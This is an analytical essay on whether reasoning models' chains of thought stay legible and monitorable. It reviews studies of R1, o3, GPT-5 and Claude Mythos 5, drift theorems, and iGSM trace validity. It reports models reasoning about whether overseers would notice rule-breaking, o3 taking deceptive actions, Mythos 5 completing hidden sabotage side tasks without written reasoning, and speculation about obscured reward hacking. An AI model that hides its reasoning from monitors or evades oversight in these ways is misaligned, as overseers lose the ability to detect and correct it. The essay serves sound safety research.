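Jose (2025) examined 14 models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. R1, its predecessor R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then wrote a coherent final answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legibly, and reasoning was less legible on harder questions. If that pattern is general, reading the reasoning will be least reliable on hard questions, where people most need it.

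In the main experiment, R1 answered each of the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond three times, with the multiple-choice options removed, which makes the questions harder. GPT-4o graded the traces for illegibility, giving higher scores to less legible text, and R1 averaged 4.30. One trace on a chemistry question contains the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" shortly before the answer.

R1 is an open model, so any company with the hardware can run it. Jose had used it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to such companies. A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist had used R1 a great deal, had seldom seen text like this from a properly configured copy, and suspected that the host was causing the problem. Nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with the same questions and grader, but on a host called Novita instead of the original host, Targon. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*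 gives the following comparison, with the Targon column recomputed from Jose's data.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

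The gibberish disappeared on the other host. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both hosts stored R1's weights in the same reduced 8-bit format, so that format alone can't explain the difference. The less accurate copy was probably the faulty one, since a host can easily damage a model by mistake but is unlikely to improve one. Nobody can check this against DeepSeek's own service, because it no longer offers R1.

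One of the note's comparisons looks stronger than it is. On the questions where Targon's traces averaged 7 or more for illegibility, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. But this comparison is limited to questions on which Targon had done especially badly, so a second attempt on any host would probably have gone somewhat better. The overall figures in the table don't have this problem.

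Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and that the paper's evidence doesn't support some of its claims. He said he should have tested each host's accuracy before trusting its traces. Others had also told him that the grader gave some bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

The two studies of R1 also differed in their tasks, rubrics and choice of traces, but these differences matter less than the host. The tasks overlapped, and the re-run also used Jose's harder version of GPQA. The rubrics could explain some middling scores. In the re-run, for instance, GPT-4o gave one trace a 5 partly because its chemical notation might confuse readers unfamiliar with it. But the rubrics can't explain gibberish, because Emmons and colleagues' grader gave nonsense at most half marks. If a fifth of R1's traces had been nonsense, its average could not have exceeded 90%.

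Counting only correct answers would have removed only some of the gibberish. In Jose's data, 60 traces scored 7 or more, and 42 of them led to wrong answers. Dropping every wrong answer leaves 18 such traces among roughly 176, or about 10%. The average would then still have been at most 95%, well below the 99.2% that R1 received. So most of the disagreement comes from the host, provided that Emmons and colleagues used a sound copy of R1.

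Jose thinks his results for Qwen models, the family that includes QwQ, depend less on the host, but he isn't confident. R1-Zero's average of 4.59 is hard to interpret because R1's score fell from 4.30 to 2.28 on another server. However, DeepSeek itself reported that R1-Zero mixed languages and was hard to read, which is separate evidence of a problem.

### Does the garbled part do any work?

Jose also tested whether models use the text that people can't read. He cut traces off once they passed a threshold of illegibility and had the models answer from what remained. Accuracy fell by 53%, which he took as a sign that the illegible parts contribute to the answer.

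We would expect accuracy to fall even if the garbled text were useless, because cutting a trace at its first garbled passage also removes everything after it, including any readable working that would have led to the answer. A more informative test would keep the rest of the trace and either delete the garbled passage or replace it with random text of the same length.

The exchange between Jose and nostalgebraist involves two separate comparisons, since garbled reasoning might be better than stopping early and still be worse than clear reasoning. In the re-run, the copy of R1 that wrote clearly also answered more accurately, although a faulty server could have caused both the gibberish and the mistakes. Nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was no better than stopping early but did not test this. Jose had also collected 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, and across all of them legibility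 had very little correlation with correctness, though on many individual questions the clearer traces did noticeably better or worse.

Jose is right that the first comparison matters for safety. If a model can use text that its overseers can't follow, that is a problem for them even if the model would have done better with clear text.

### What a weaker reader can use

The weaker-model test of Roytburg and colleagues doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the text. They split each trace into sentences and gave a weak model the problem along with the first few. The weak model then had up to 1,024 tokens to finish the job. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the trace, adding three sentences at a time, and averaged the results:

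transfer score = the weak model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points

Suppose a weak model starts to succeed a quarter of the way through one trace and nine-tenths of the way through another, and keeps succeeding from there on. The first trace scores about 75% and the second about 10%.

A trace could score well on this measure just by stating the answer in its first line. The team therefore also recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the models' ranking stayed much the same.

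The study covered 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The main weak readers were Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and a version of Meta's Llama with about one billion. These two readers ranked the 12 models in nearly the same order.

Transfer scores had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (−0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1), so more accurate models tended to write traces that helped weak readers less. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the highest-performing models rank lowest. That is true of the two GPT-OSS models, which had the best accuracy and came eleventh and ninth for transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, next in accuracy at 70% each, came first and third. A correlation calculated from the 12 models' overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance with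 so few models. These results give little reason to think that ability itself makes reasoning hard to follow.

Trace length correlates more closely with transfer, at 0.68. Traces from OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second, averaged 5,716 tokens, while those from Gemma-3-12B, which ranked seventh, averaged 686. Weak readers evidently benefit when the reasoning is spelled out. Developers have reasons to want shorter traces, because every token costs money and takes time.

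Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether traces with high transfer scores are also easier to check. Weak monitors judged whether a trace's answer was right. Some wrong traces contained an error the researchers had planted, and others contained the models' own mistakes.

On mathematics, the better a model's traces transferred, the more often Phi-3-Mini was right when it flagged one as wrong (a correlation of 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones). On the logic puzzles with planted errors, better transfer meant fewer false alarms, but the monitor didn't find more of the errors. On the science questions, no positive relationship remained once the team controlled for length. The team attributes this to small models lacking the facts needed to check graduate-level science, which a clearly written trace doesn't supply.

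The monitors' success on mathematics varied widely between models. On a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, they scored 0.83 out of 1 on GPT-OSS-120B's planted errors but only 0.47 on its natural mistakes. The scores for R1 were 0.90 and 0.85. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the models made their natural mistakes on problems of different difficulty. The study also doesn't show that training for transfer would make errors easier to catch.

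All three studies used models in place of human readers for their main results. A person may be worse than Gemini at following 5,000 tokens of repetitive algebra but better than Phi-3-Mini at noticing that an argument makes no sense.

### Familiar words with unfamiliar meanings

The strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's o3, a model released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI quote reasoning from a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training.

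In one test, instructions told the model not to use code for its calculations. While reasoning about whether anyone would notice if it did, the model wrote that "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In another test, it considered what "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)" might depend on. A reader can understand the general meaning of both passages but can't tell what "vantage" or "illusions" adds.

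The OpenAI post also describes a change that is harder to notice than these odd-looking words. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and more often to mean whatever was overseeing or scoring it from outside the scenario. The researchers found this only after extensive reading by hand. GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, used "Redwood", apparently from the safety organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In five tests it used the word more often than "OpenAI".

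A grader looking for gibberish would probably pass a sentence about a scoreboard, because it is grammatical and uses only familiar words. But someone who took "scoreboard" literally would not realize that the model was thinking about its own reward. All three measurements above could miss this kind of illegibility.

It also limits what people can learn from a trace about a model's motives. In several tests o3 took a deceptive action, and the researchers could not tell why from the text. A comment under *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* explains that the reasoning is often "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model acted.

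Researchers might choose the oddest excerpts to publish. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant guessed that the public was seeing perhaps the strangest trace in a thousand. Another cited counts from earlier work on o3, in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text. The odd words were more common on GPQA science questions than in tests for deception, so the sensitive subject matter of those tests didn't cause them. The first participant conceded that the words are very common. But "overshadow" is rare in ordinary text, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of a typical trace the word makes hard to read.

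*人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports a podcast interview in which Schoen estimated that "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade" have something close to their English meaning about a third of the time. The rest of the time, they are too vague to define. "Craft" seemed to mark the move from private reasoning to the text for the user, as in "let's craft message to final". This is one reader's rough estimate, reported second-hand, but few people outside OpenAI have read as many of these traces as he has.

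GPT-5's reasoning has some of the same vocabulary. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 (*Evaluation reports*). One passage of reasoning from that evaluation alternates between sense and nonsense. Notes about saving a trained model and writing the code step by step appear among lines such as "Ear illusions" and "Now sedation". In places the model wrote quotation marks where a word should be. This passage is an extreme case, though, and GPT-5's reasoning is usually terse but possible to follow.

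OpenAI's models may write unusually strange reasoning. A participant in the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours* had read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other families, and found nothing nearly as strange as o3's. Another replied that some developers may have trained their models' reasoning to look normal, which outsiders can't check. They disagree about the cause, but neither disputes that most of the traces people can read today look far more like English than o3's do.

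### Denser reasoning in 2026

More recent models show some signs of becoming harder to read, though none of the published figures is as dramatic as the o3 excerpts. The same discussion quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on tests by Apollo Research. Non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the tokens in that model's reasoning, about 34 times the 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentence around them, so a reader who knew both languages could have followed it. They became more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

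Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anthropic also ran a test closer to a measure of coverage, using mathematics and physics problems that have only a few known routes to the answer. When the model answered correctly, a judge checked whether the trace contained one of those routes. Mythos 5's traces did about as often as those of other recent Claude models.

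The two findings are compatible. Mythos 5's reasoning may have become less legible without losing coverage, just as an expert's hurried notes can name the right theorem and still be hard for anyone else to follow. The loss of legibility would matter little to a strong automated monitor but more to a person.

The UK government's AI Security Institute examined a version of Mythos 5 before its release, with access to the full traces. The institute gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without being detected. The model could often do both without writing out any reasoning, although its sabotage was then usually less subtle. The institute concluded that Mythos 5 will be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models, but warned that its tasks were simple and its testing limited. Anthropic agrees that the model is probably harder to monitor than its recent Opus models,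 but found it about as easy to monitor as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, or slightly easier.

A legibility grader would have had nothing to read in those silent cases. Emmons and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, but there are fewer such tasks as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning.

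## Why does written reasoning drift from ordinary language?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer whatever the wording before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write out what such training increases. (RLVR, "reinforcement learning with verifiable reward", is their name for it.) Let M be the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. Its chance of giving the right answer y to a problem x is a sum over every trace z it might write:

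M(y | x) = Σ M(z | x) × M(y | x, z)

The wording of a trace affects the reward only through the last factor, the chance that the model answers correctly after writing it. If "12 pens" and "12 pens vantage" leave the model equally likely to answer seven, both earn the same reward.

A useless word can become common by luck. DeepSeek's scheme makes 16 attempts per question. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If "vantage" happens to appear in two successes and two failures, its net advantage is about 2.3, and training makes it more likely. On other questions, chance makes the word less likely, and these changes cancel on average. But the word's frequency can drift a long way before they cancel, and the reward does not correct the drift.

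Meta's FAIR CodeGen team saw whole stretches of gibberish spread in a similar way while training the coding model described in *CWM* (2025). Gibberish usually lowered the reward, so it became rarer at first. It could later increase again, especially on software tasks in which the model worked as an agent, because some attempts that contained it succeeded and training reinforced them.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) identifies two factors that may limit drift. Developers often reduce the reward when the model's text becomes unlike what it wrote before reinforcement learning. The model also has to write its answers in a human language, which makes a separate language for reasoning inefficient.

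Neither force reliably keeps reasoning in ordinary language. The penalty does little to stop a familiar word from taking on a new meaning, as "scoreboard" did in o3's reasoning. A model can also switch between two styles. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's June 2026 system card on illegible reasoning that appeared in a few training environments during long attempts. The model used invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, then usually returned to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person.

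### Codes that agents invented

Experiments with much simpler systems had already shown that a reward for success can create or change a language. In 2018 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained small neural networks from scratch to cooperate in a simulated world, where the networks could send one another abstract symbols. The networks received a reward for reaching goals and developed a code whose symbols combined somewhat like words.

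In 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues took networks that had already learned human language and trained them on referential games, in which a speaker describes an object and a listener has to pick it out. The networks' language drifted, and some words changed meaning.

In these games, a speaker got no reward if its partner misinterpreted its message, so the two networks had to change their language together. A model writing a chain of thought has no partner, and the text only has to be usable by the model that wrote it.

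### Drift without a ceiling

To prove anything about drift, Sullivan and Koller need a number for it. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions, here H for what people would write and M for what the model writes:

D(H ‖ M) = Σ H(t) × ln(H(t) ÷ M(t))

The sum runs over every possible text t. The result is zero if the distributions match. It becomes large if people often write things to which the model gives a tiny probability. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Language drift is the expected value of this divergence over problems x that people might pose:

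LD(M) = E[D(H(z, y | x) ‖ M(z, y | x))]

Nobody can calculate H, but the proofs require only that it exists. The definition covers both the answer y and the trace z.

Their first theorem concerns outcome-based reinforcement learning. Over all training runs in which the reward never falls,

sup LD(M) = ∞

so drift has no upper limit. The proof constructs a model M* that writes, for each problem, the trace people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. It then mixes M* with the starting model M₀:

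Mₙ = M₀ ÷ (n + 1) + M* × n ÷ (n + 1)

As n grows, the mixture earns at least as much reward as the starting model, while the probability of every ordinary trace shrinks towards zero.

Supervised fine-tuning behaves differently, because its training loss includes the wording of the examples. If the model stops giving an example trace a reasonable probability, the loss rises sharply. The second theorem therefore gives a finite ceiling γ for any run in which the loss never rises:

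LD(M) ≤ γ < ∞

The ceiling can still be high because it depends partly on how far the examples are from human language. A model fine-tuned on gibberish would learn gibberish without violating the theorem.

Both results describe what training allows. The first proof applies to any sequence of models with non-decreasing reward, even one that goes from English to nonsense in a single step. Real training takes small steps and can reinforce only text that the model has produced. Sullivan and Koller say that the reward permits drift but doesn't by itself cause it. They also cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the starting model, which would tend to preserve the model's original language.

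They hypothesize that drift happens anyway because some tasks are new to the model. If a model can already solve a kind of problem some of the time, training mostly makes it more reliable, and its language hardly needs to change. If it has to discover a new way of working, it is also more likely to stumble on new ways of writing.

### Thirty small training runs

Sullivan and Koller tested this on three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using outcome-based reinforcement learning and, separately, supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.

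To estimate drift, the researchers cut each trace at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-following models guess the answer the trace was leading to. The models couldn't see the question, so they had to rely on the reasoning. In the table, a negative difference means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. The differences are areas under a curve, so their signs and order are easier to interpret than their sizes.

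| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Correct after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Correct after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Same, at matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Difference when sibling models read | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

The first row counts a problem as correct if either the first or the last answer was right. The untrained models didn't stop after answering but made up another question, and the automatic scorer graded only the last answer. About two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and only their traces became harder to follow.

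That fits the hypothesis, but the comparison between "new" and "familiar" tasks is also a comparison between two models and Qwen, which differs from them in earlier training and ability. Training one model on both kinds of task would be a stronger test.

The drift was mild too. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 before a 30% discount. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning wrote that "The total cost of the dog is $100" and still reached the right answer, $70. In another problem, someone has two fewer jewels than a friend who has 25, and the model wrote "2 - 25 = 23". Sullivan and Koller interpret the dog sentence as a change in what the words refer to. It could also be a small model's mistake, and telling the two apart would require checking whether the model uses the words that way consistently across many traces.

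Some of the measured difference in legibility may also reflect the order and length of the text. Llama's reinforcement-learning traces tend to restate the facts of the problem in full sentences before calculating, while the fine-tuned traces get to the arithmetic sooner. A reader who sees 60% of a wordy trace may therefore have seen less of the calculation.

In the last row, the readers were copies of the same model, trained by the same method with other random seeds. The Llama and Gemma copies trained by reinforcement learning were worse at interpreting one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned copies were. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. If so, a developer can't rely on one copy to interpret the reasoning of another that has drifted. However, the fine-tuned copies should share a style anyway, since they all imitated the same solutions.

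The models were at least using what they wrote. In the Llama reinforcement-learning runs, replacing a model's reasoning trace with one of similar length from another problem lowered the probability of the original answer by roughly 0.6 to 0.7.

### Does a higher score require less readable text?

The third theorem has the most alarming interpretation. For any limit r on drift there is a looser limit s that allows a higher reward:

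max reward with LD ≤ s > max reward with LD ≤ r

Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance on the hardest tasks. That doesn't follow, as a simple example shows.

Suppose a problem has two possible answers. Of the people who try it, 60% give the right one and 40% the wrong one, and all of them explain themselves clearly. A model gives the right answer with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε. Whichever answer it gives, its explanations are exactly like those of the people who gave that answer. The traces then add nothing to the divergence, which comes entirely from the answers:

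LD = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ (1 − ε)) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ ε)

The measured drift is about 1.2 nats at an error rate of ε = 0.01 and about 3.0 nats at ε = 0.0001. Each further hundredfold cut in the error rate adds about 1.8 nats, without limit. The model counts as drifting because it has stopped making a common human mistake, even though a person could read all of its reasoning.

A model could write exactly as people do half the time, mistakes included, and produce gibberish the other half. Its divergence would be at most ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. By this measure, it would have drifted less than the perfectly readable model that is right 99% of the time.

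The proof of the theorem works the same way as the example. The best possible model gives one answer with complete certainty, while people give every answer some probability, so the divergence between the two is infinite whatever the traces look like. The theorem also doesn't establish how much limiting drift reduces accuracy. In the example, holding drift to 3 nats loses about one correct answer in 10,000.

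Sullivan and Koller concede that the shift can be entirely in the answers, but they argue that it still counts as language drift. Their example is a task that people nearly always get wrong. If a model kept the usual human traces but answered correctly, it would be pairing wrong reasoning with right answers, so the traces would no longer mean what they appear to mean.

This is a good objection to a model that keeps the usual traces, but a model can instead write unusual ones that are correct. If one person in a thousand would find a proof and a model finds it 99% of the time, the model has drifted by about 4.6 nats, yet a mathematician could still check every line of the proof.

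Some problems may require ideas that people can't follow, but that claim would need separate evidence. Sullivan and Koller did not test this theorem in their experiments, though they intend to. They cite DeepSeek's finding that a reward for consistent language slightly reduced performance. That finding is evidence about one reward in one training run, and the theorem would be just as true if the reward had not reduced performance.

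### Four possible causes

If higher scores don't have to come with stranger text, there must be another reason why some models write more strangely than others. Four explanations have some support, and several could apply to the same model.

| Suggested cause | How odd wording would arise | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The search for new methods also turns up new ways of writing | More drift where the starting model usually fails |
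| Pressure for short traces | Shorter text earns more reward | Wording that saves tokens |
| Inherited habits | A new model learns from an older model's traces | The same odd words in successive models |
| Punishment of bad thoughts | Training penalises what the traces reveal | Traces that are harder to monitor |

Pressure for short traces seems the most natural explanation for clipped language, but clipping does not always save tokens. The post *The unintelligibility is ours* examined clipped language in DeepSeek V3.2, whose developers had penalised long traces. Given puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model wrote fairly complete sentences at first, then began to drop verbs and spaces. It also shortened the animals' names, often without saving tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand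 and 89 with the words written out.

The traces also contained occasional Chinese. One phrase meaning "don't know either" had a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a slip people make when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. A model doesn't type, so it had presumably learned the error from human text. The post concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes.

These details are evidence against an efficient new code, but they don't rule out pressure to keep reasoning short. A length penalty could push a model towards the style of a person writing in a hurry. The model would then pick up the useful habits of that style, such as dropping verbs to save tokens, along with the useless ones.

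An informal experiment on the same forum, LessWrong, looked for compression by comparing the mix of tokens in reasoning from two versions of a small Qwen model. The version with more reinforcement learning used a less varied mix, with about 0.7 bits less entropy per token. Packing more information into each token would be expected to raise entropy. This is only weak evidence against compression, because ordinary prose also has variety that carries little information, such as a choice between two similar adjectives. Training might remove that variety first and begin to compress the real content later.

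The system-card passage in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* gives evidence both for and against compression as a cause of the drift. The model seems to be working through a game of solitaire, using arrows and card symbols instead of sentences. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* tentatively describes this as compression. But the passage also contains rows of skull emojis and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH", neither of which saves tokens.

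GPT-5 may have picked up words such as "illusions" from o3, which also uses them. Developers often prepare a new model by fine-tuning it on an older model's traces, and the new model learns the oddities in those traces too. If OpenAI did this, the words' appearance in both models is closer to one piece of evidence than two. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked why OpenAI wouldn't have filtered out the strange traces, and suggested that almost all of them may have been at least a little strange. Outsiders don't know whether any of this happened, and it wouldn't explain how o3 acquired the words.

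*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* speculates that OpenAI rewarded o3 for exploiting flaws in its tasks while punishing it for reasoning openly about doing so, and that the model learned to write obscurely. A commenter on the post finds this implausible because, in published tests, o3 was about as easy to monitor as o4-mini and Kimi K2, and easier than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning looks far cleaner. If training had taught o3 to hide its thoughts, we would expect it to be harder to monitor.

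The same reply cites Schoen's view that the worst degradation came from the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's safety training. Repeated strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were much rarer before that stage, although words like "watchers" had already drifted. So o3's language probably has at least two causes. The repetition also shows that a model can become much harder to read without coming near the finite ceiling for fine-tuning, so the ceiling gives little reassurance in practice.

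### Is drift the default?

*The unintelligibility is ours* argues that strong models probably won't abandon English. People solving hard problems invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they don't invent whole languages. Lojban, a language designed to be less ambiguous than ordinary speech, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. A good essayist also fits far more into a paragraph than a typical reasoning trace does, so a more capable model could write more densely in English and still be readable.

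Critics in the discussion replied that languages seldom begin as inventions and instead change gradually. Human speech stays intelligible because other people have to understand it, but a chain of thought has no such audience. These critics expect familiar words to change their meanings, as happened in o3, rather than an alien language to appear, unless developers take steps to prevent it. They add that even a modest change can defeat a monitor.

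The sceptics argue that o3 is an outlier among models trained by reinforcement learning. To one participant who had read reasoning from both models, R1-Zero seemed more legible than o3, even though DeepSeek trained it without the readability measures it later used for R1. The sceptics think readability depends on details such as the traces a model starts from, and that reasoning which starts out readable can stay so through a great deal of training.

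Both positions are hard to test with released models. Supporters of the first view can treat any unreadable model as evidence of drift and say that any readable one may have been secretly corrected, so no model can count against their view. Sceptics can likewise blame any unreadable model on faulty training. Faults are sometimes the cause, and *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* showed that a badly configured server probably produced much of the gibberish in Jose's R1 traces. But sceptics need evidence of a fault in each case.

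Claude was long the sceptics' most convenient example. According to the discussion, Anthropic stopped directly rewarding or penalising its models' reasoning from Claude 4.5 on, and the reasoning stayed readable. But those models had first learned from the traces of earlier models that did receive such training, so they weren't a clean test of what happens without it. The solitaire passage now shows that a Claude model can produce reasoning as hard to read as most of o3's, though only in a few environments.

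Experiments with a known starting point and a known reward can give better evidence, and the 30 runs of Sullivan and Koller are a modest example. With no reward for readability, two models drifted a little and one didn't measurably drift. They used DAPO, an algorithm designed without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the runs give little idea how well that penalty works. The runs and the changing vocabulary of o3 suggest that some shift in meaning is likely when a model trains for long on hard tasks and nobody intervenes, but they give much less reason to expect text that people can't read.

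### Working vocabulary or residue?

Odd words may help the model reason, or they may be left over from training, like "vantage" in the lucky attempts above. If they are leftovers, developers could remove them without losing performance.

The long repetitions in o3's traces are probably a by-product that doesn't help it reason. When a LessWrong user asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of words it often uses, it tried ciphers and synonyms without success, then got stuck in a loop and wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times. If each word helped the model reason, it would be unlikely to need so many copies. Its failure to explain the words is weaker evidence, since a model may be able to reason with a word it can't define on request, much as people follow grammar rules they couldn't state.

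Other odd words clearly carry meaning. A reader, and presumably the model, would take "Watchers might check" to mean that something may be overseeing the task. Deleting "watchers" would remove part of the thought, but replacing it with "graders" might lose nothing. Models can also use text that people can't read. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues, who prompted models to compress text into such a form and found that models could still use it with little loss.

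A direct test would be to rewrite the strange passages in plain English, keeping their apparent meaning, and have the model continue from there. If accuracy held up, the model did not need the original wording, though it might still need the content. If accuracy fell, either the odd words contributed something that the translation missed, or the model had adapted so closely to its own style that it performed badly in any other.

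## Does a well-formed chain of reasoning have to be a valid one?

A trace with ordinary words, good grammar and correct sums can still contain a step that doesn't follow. Odd words would at least be a sign that something may be wrong, but without them a reader may not notice the bad step unless they go back to the problem. Finding such steps in prose takes a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Puduppully and colleagues therefore used iGSM, the artificial word problems whose traces a program can check. Ye, Xu and colleagues created iGSM to study how models reason in *Physics of Language Models* (2024). They concluded that small models trained on it learn to plan, but the newer experiments by Puduppully and colleagues are less encouraging.

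### Counting organs in a salt marsh

One iGSM problem gives four facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut).
- The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

How many organs does the salt marsh have? The biology is nonsense because a program generates the sentences. Arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping the remainder. A valid trace gives each quantity a letter and works through them in order:

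| Letter | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w | ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | manatees per marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, which leaves 16 |
| z | organs per marsh | A × m = 336, which leaves 14 |

The walruses are irrelevant. No sentence before the question mentions the last two quantities, so the model must have learned that ilea and salivary glands are both organs.

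The checker applies four tests. A step that used the letter K would fail because the trace never defines K. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail on arithmetic, and a trace that stopped at m would fail because it never reaches the quantity in the question. The fourth test compares the inputs of each step with those the problem specifies. Suppose the trace contained m = A + w = 21 + 18 = 16. Its grammar and arithmetic are correct and the final answer is still 14, but the checker rejects it because the step adds manatees per marsh to ilea per manatee.

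A mathematician might defend that step, since A and Q are equal in the problem and either can replace the other. The checker is stricter here than logic requires, which matters for the results below.

One of the model's own traces contains a clearer error. In the problem, the number of document boxes in each athletic backpack, W, equals the number of classrooms at Pinnacle High, which is 0. The model instead copied f, the number of sociology labs at a different school, and wrote "W = f = 17". The equation is correct as written, since f was 17, but the problem gives no reason to use f. The final answer was right because the trace never used W again.

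### Problems longer than any in training

The main model had 124 million parameters, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-OSS-120B. Puduppully and colleagues trained it from scratch only on valid traces for problems that needed up to 15 operations, then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. The last two rows of this table are calculated from their counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
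|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Of those traces, share that passed every check of syntax and arithmetic | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |
| Valid traces that led to a correct answer | 99.5% | 96.0% | 93.7% |
| Invalid traces that led to a correct answer | 41% | 32% | 32% |

At 23 operations, 2,010 correct answers came with traces that had no errors of syntax or arithmetic, but 384 of those traces (19%) were invalid. In 234 of the 384, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or the step gave the right result anyway, and a mathematician might accept some of these as substitutions. Excluding all 234 lowers the share of invalid traces to 7%. At 15 operations, fewer than one in 200 such traces were invalid, even without this exclusion.

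iGSM's small numbers also let mistakes pass without consequence. In another 119 of the 384 traces, a later multiplication by zero wiped out the error. Zeros are so common that a program which always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. With larger numbers, more of these mistakes would have produced wrong answers. A correct answer would then have been better evidence of a valid trace, although the model's steps would have been no better.

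Checking the trace was still worthwhile. On the longest problems, a valid trace led to the right answer 94% of the time and an invalid one only 32% of the time. But a person without the checker could not have used this difference, because many of the invalid traces looked fine.

The main figures come from one training run. Two other runs, one of them twice as long, answered 47% and 59% of the 23-operation problems correctly. In all three runs, about 30% of the correct answers had invalid traces, so this share varied less than the accuracy did.

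### Traces about canned peas

In a second set of experiments, Puduppully and colleagues damaged the training traces. They trained one model on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems but with the correct final answers. In one test problem, each bass has 11 of one kind of bone, and each shark has the same number of another kind. Asked how many bones a shark has, the model wrote three steps about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, set all these quantities to zero, and correctly answered 11. It wrote the same three steps, with some letters changed, for a problem about newts and skinks, and correctly answered 7.

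This model answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly without ever writing a valid trace. But a model trained with no traces did better, so the result is not strong evidence that a trace's content doesn't matter.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
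| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All shuffled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

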